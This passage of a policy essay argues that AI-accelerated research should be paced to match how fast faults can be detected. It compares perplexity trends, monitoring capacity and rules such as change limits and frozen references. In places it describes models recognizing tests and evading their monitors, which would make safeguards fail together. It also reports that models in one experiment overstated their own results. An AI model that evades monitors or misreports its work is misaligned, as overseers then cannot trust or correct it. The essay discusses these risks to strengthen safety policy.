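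OpenAI prefers to measure the models themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that companies compare how well their models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so lower scores are better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

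In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Pretraining accounts for only part of a model's capability, though. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. The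 test set is also small and comes from OpenAI's own code.

A fifth kind of evidence comes from testing whether AI can do a research project from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars, and the models' write-ups overstated their results. The test compared models against only one human invention, so it is weak evidence about research in general. Still, it suggests that AI can speed up research a lot before it can do all of it.

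#### What caused the acceleration?

The cause of the recent acceleration is uncertain because companies changed several things at once. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI's loss could have fallen without automated researchers, because the company fixed a two-year failure to scale up pretraining and then applied two years of accumulated human research in one model. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the same site, compares Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 with a similar one at OpenAI in 2024. Each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, and large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both accelerations if Anthropic adopted it later than OpenAI.

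The 2024 acceleration in AI capabilities is hard to explain because several changes happened at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that within a few months, developers gave models more computing power to answer questions, used more reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning. Separating these effects would require ablations with very expensive training runs. If AI itself is not the main cause of the acceleration, the pace may not keep rising as AI improves, but developers still have more changes to check.

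### Suspects and pairs

Suppose a team ships r changes per day and takes T days (the detection time) to identify the cause of a fault after shipping it. The team ships about rT changes in that time, and any of them could be the cause. A clash between two changes could also be the cause, and n candidate changes form n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

The Claude Code bug that erased the model's reasoning took 15 days to fix, so 15 days is a realistic detection time for a subtle fault. The table's last column assumes that one change in 50 is harmful.

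| Changes per day | Detection time | Suspects | Pairs | Harmful changes live at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 days | 15 | 105 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 15 days | 150 | 11,175 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.5 days | 15 | 105 | 0.3 |
| 45 | 15 days | 675 | 227,475 | 13.5 |

If a team makes changes ten times as fast but takes just as long to detect a fault, ten times as many changes could have caused it, and about a hundred times as many pairs of changes. To keep the number of suspect changes constant, the team has to detect faults ten times as fast. If changes had multiplied 45-fold, as Anthropic's code output per engineer has, a team that once shipped one change a day would have to find each fault within eight hours to keep the number of suspect changes at 15.

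The last column matters even if no two changes ever interact. If harmful changes arrive at random, a team investigating one fault has a 26% chance of having another live at the same time when it ships one change a day, and a 95% chance when it ships ten. At the faster rate, overlapping faults like those on Anthropic's servers in 2025 would be normal, and fixing one would seldom make the symptoms disappear.

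However, a team that can rebuild every earlier version can find a single fault with far fewer tests than there are pairs of changes. It tests the version halfway through the list of changes to see whether the fault is there, then keeps halving the list. This takes four tests for 15 changes and eight for 150. The method also works when two changes cause a fault only in combination. The fault appears when the later change is added, so the first search finds that change. The team then combines it with progressively shorter lists of the earlier changes to find the other. For 150 changes, which form 11,175 pairs, the two searches take at most 16 tests.

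This works well for a fault that shows up every time, such as a crash, but when the fault is a small drop in quality, any of the tests can be wrong. Suppose each test has an 80% chance of detecting the fault and a 5% chance of a false alarm, as in the earlier trial calculations. If four of the eight tests include the fault, the chance that all eight results are correct is about a third. Learned changes are harder still, because each test may require retraining, and at a week per test, eight tests take about two months.

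Faster research is most dangerous when faults are hard to notice and get trained into the model's weights. A team could reasonably ship dozens of small, reversible tool fixes a day while allowing only one change to its reward signals at a time.

### Could many safeguards fail together?

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a fast gain in capabilities could break many of the assumptions behind AI safety at once. A safety method may work on a weaker system only because that system cannot, for example, recognize that it is being tested or find a way around its monitor. Yudkowsky expects many of these problems to stay hidden until the system is capable enough to be dangerous, and then to appear at about the same time.

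His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, and for most of history people's desires served reproduction fairly well. Then technology advanced very quickly by evolutionary standards, and people invented contraception. Natural selection was far too slow to correct the resulting mismatch between desires and reproduction.

Safeguards that depend on the same assumption can fail together even if they don't affect each other, unlike the interactions measured in earlier sections. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same action 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that a new model can recognize all three and then evades them every time, the overall chance that all three miss rises to about 5.1%, roughly 50 times higher. Testing the safeguards separately on the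 old model would not reveal this increase.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers may get only one attempt with the first system that could cause a catastrophe, but disagrees that they can learn little beforehand. Researchers can study how safeguards fail in weaker systems and produce small versions of the failures on purpose. He also expects AI to gradually get better at improving AI, by doing the same kind of research that people do. AI could then help with safety research well before it could improve itself extremely quickly.

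Christiano thinks natural selection is a weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape training. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He argues that if careful breeders had bred people for friendliness and kept checking the results, those people would probably be friendly across the range of current human behaviour. But he accepts that AI could transform the world within years, and possibly months, of first having a large impact.

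Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree largely about whether warning signs arrive early enough to use. Pachocki's post gives some support to each side. He predicts that as loss falls further, the main methods of checking models' alignment will get worse and models will become more aware of when they are being tested or trained. One advance would then weaken several safeguards together, as Yudkowsky feared. But OpenAI can see the trend before the safeguards have failed completely, as Christiano expected. Whether there is time to replace them depends on how fast the research moves.

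Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies on an assumption closer to Christiano's view. The assumption, called "approximate continuity", is that general capabilities will not jump suddenly if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow smoothly. If it holds, developers can test each safeguard on slightly weaker systems and fix it before the next advance.

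Progress can be continuous in this sense and still be fast. If AI increases research effort, capabilities could rise smoothly with that effort while rising quickly over time. OpenAI's accelerating loss is therefore compatible with the assumption, but the data cannot test it properly because they show loss against date rather than computing power or research effort.

If gw's explanation is right, two years of gradual research reached OpenAI's models in one large step. The change from one model to the next can be abrupt even when progress in the laboratory is continuous. Testing a safeguard on the previous model would then give developers little warning of problems with the next one, so developers who rely on continuity have to keep the steps between tested systems small.

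### Reasons not to slow down

AI can speed up testing and diagnosis as well as research. Agents can write tests, read logs and search for a faulty change at any hour. If research and fault detection both become ten times faster, the number of changes that could have caused a given fault does not rise.

Some parts of diagnosis don't get faster. Suppose 3 of the 15 days are spent waiting for user reports and human review, and AI makes the other 12 ten times faster. Detection then takes 4.2 days. At ten changes a day, that leaves 42 suspect changes and 861 pairs, far fewer than 150 and 11,175 but more than the original 15 and 105. This is an example of Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much speeding up the rest can help. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

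Delay can also cause harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On a smaller scale, a rule that delays every change also delays repairs, and it makes the system less safe if a security fix has to wait behind 50 routine edits. Urgent fixes therefore need a separate route, with a full evaluation soon after.

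A company that slows down alone may also lose customers and influence to a less careful one, and governments have a similar worry about China. But Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI does more of the research, this advantage matters more than a lead of a few months, because more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments. The argument is weaker if export controls fail, or if China pools its computing power and American companies do not.

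Slowing American companies might also slow Chinese ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues note in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. This could reduce the disadvantage of slowing down, although it would not affect progress China makes independently.

These are good arguments against a long, unconditional halt. They are weaker arguments against slowing down changes that nobody can yet evaluate, because making unchecked changes faster doesn't necessarily speed up progress. In the experiments on self-revising agents, removing harmful additions improved both old and new abilities.

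### What would have to keep up

Faster change remains safe only if detection speeds up in proportion. Several things limit detection, and better models do not ease all of them.

One limit is human attention. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work for further examination each week, and that about 50 of the highest-priority ones, or one in 2,000, go to people. If agents did ten times as much work and the same number of people checked it, the share would fall to one in 20,000. An automated filter can make this acceptable only if it reliably ranks the serious cases highest. To check that, people would also have to examine a random sample of the records it ranked low.

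Anthropic also checks actions before agents carry them out. In August 2026 its system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A low rate could mean that agents rarely attempt dangerous actions or that the system misses most of them. Planting known dangerous actions and counting how many the system blocks would distinguish the two.

The compute used for testing has to grow too. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some training methods help little, or even do harm, in small models but help a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in a run with 100,000 times as much compute. A harmful effect could grow with scale in the same way. A company whose agents test thousands of ideas on small models would still need large runs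 to check the combination it plans to use, and it can afford only a few.

The tests must also stay informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Using AI to write and grade new tests would help, but the models in Epoch AI's experiment exaggerated their own success. The agent that makes a change should therefore not be the only judge of whether it worked.

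The last limit on speed is whether changes can be reversed. Finding a fault within an hour helps little if the faulty version has already produced training data for its successor, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins. Developers need to know which version produced which data so that they can remove the faulty version's data later.

### Comparing the pacing rules

"Pacing" is a vague term. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows how to implement it, so supporters and opponents can argue about it with different policies in mind. Amodei defines it as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have done so, without halting progress.

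Four simple rules could turn that aim into practice. They differ most in what happens when research speeds up.

| Rule | Effect if changes arrive ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| Allow at most ten changes to await evaluation | The number of untested changes stays at ten, and the rest have to wait |
| Compare every version with a frozen reference system | The current system moves away from the reference ten times as fast |
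| Re-evaluate after a set amount of progress | Evaluations are needed more often as progress speeds up |
| Pause for 30 days between model generations | Ten times as many changes can pile up during each pause |

#### A limit on changes awaiting evaluation

Suppose a team can evaluate five changes a day and allows up to ten to wait. When ten are waiting, each waits about two days. If AI doubles the speed of evaluation, the team can make twice as many changes under the same limit. The main advantage of this rule over a fixed limit on changes per day is that it never slows research more than testing requires.

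The team has to decide what counts as one change. Developers can bundle 20 edits into one release if the team counts releases, while counting edits treats a rewritten reward signal the same as a corrected typo. Giving riskier changes a separate, smaller allowance would help. The rule also does nothing about faults that pass evaluation, as the Claude Code bug did, so a team with a short queue can still take a long time to detect them.

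#### A frozen reference system

Comparing new versions with a frozen reference reveals small losses that add up, as does the comparison with the original device that the FDA asks for. Suppose 50 updates each lower a success rate of 70% by 0.2 percentage points. By the formula in the previous section, detecting one of these losses would take about 820,000 trials per version, while detecting the total loss of ten points would take about 350.

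The reference does not show which updates caused the loss, and it becomes less useful as the system takes on tasks the old version could never do. Keeping several references, perhaps one from each quarter, would narrow the search.

A related idea is to freeze the AI that does the research instead of the system it studies. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses a rule that would let companies use only models at least a certain number of months old for AI research. If this lag is longer than the time it takes to detect a model's faults, developers will usually find them before the model begins to change its successors. The goblin habit lasted about four months, so a three-month lag would have been too short to catch it.

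#### Re-evaluation after a set amount of progress

Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, since replaced, required a full assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. It was sensible to include both triggers, because a model can improve a great deal without a larger training run.

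Pachocki proposes shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. If companies had to re-evaluate after every fall of 0.02 in log-perplexity, they would do so every 11 months at OpenAI's old rate and every 47 days at the new one.

Perplexity alone would be a bad trigger, because the jump from GPT-4o to o3 would not have set it off. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open models with the same perplexity, capabilities still rise 52% as fast as at the open frontier. If the result also applies to closed models, a cap on perplexity might only halve the pace of improvement. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that such a cap would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

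In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) explains that comparing companies is also difficult because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 100. The one that divides it into 125 tokens scores 0.80 per token, and the one that divides it into 160 scores 0.63. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct this, but a company could still game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but have very poor perplexity on ordinary text. They still consider the limit better than nothing.

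#### Pauses between model generations

A pause gives slow harms time to appear and evaluators time to work. But if research continues during the pause, improvements accumulate and all enter the next model together. At ten changes a day, 30 days of research would add 300 changes at once, with 44,850 pairs that could interact. Zach Stein-Perlman raises a version of this objection in a reply to Davidmanheim, pointing out that a limit on trained models lets algorithmic progress keep accumulating.

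A pause in changing the system is safest if the research also pauses, or if developers introduce the accumulated changes gradually afterwards. Otherwise, the pause can replace many small steps with one large one, and the evidence on step size suggests that smaller steps are safer.

#### Limiting the resources for research

Companies could also slow research by giving it less computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates this with a company that cuts the share of computing power it uses to improve capabilities from 64% to 19% and raises the share for other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. This approach would slow change and increase the resources for checking it, but it would not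 ensure that anyone checks a particular change.

Any such rule needs verification. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that auditors have to know how a company uses its computing power even if the rule concerns something else, such as which models may do research. Otherwise the company could do the prohibited work on computers that nobody monitors.

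For a single team, the best starting point is a limit on untested changes combined with a frozen reference. The limit ties the pace of change to the team's ability to test, and comparison with the frozen reference catches some of the losses that individual tests miss. Neither requires agreement between companies or a single measure of intelligence. However, they would not stop a race between companies, because a company could meet both conditions and still advance extremely quickly.

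### What safety frameworks and laws require

Company frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, includes one for speed. A model reaches the "critical" level of self-improvement if it causes a generational advance, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a doubling, would fall well short of such a threshold. The threshold also does not depend on how long developers take to find faults, so progress at four times the 2024 speed would not trigger it even if they were finding faults more slowly than before.

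California's law SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and send it a summary of their assessments of risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law does not limit the number of changes between summaries, so a developer making ten changes a day could make about 900.

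Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and to run lighter evaluations at set points during development. Like the Californian law, the code regulates assessment and disclosure more than speed.

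Stricter rules are still proposals. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for American legislation with mandatory testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, and speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. Evaluators inside a company could measure what the published figures leave out, including how many changes the company makes before testing them and how long its faults go unexplained.
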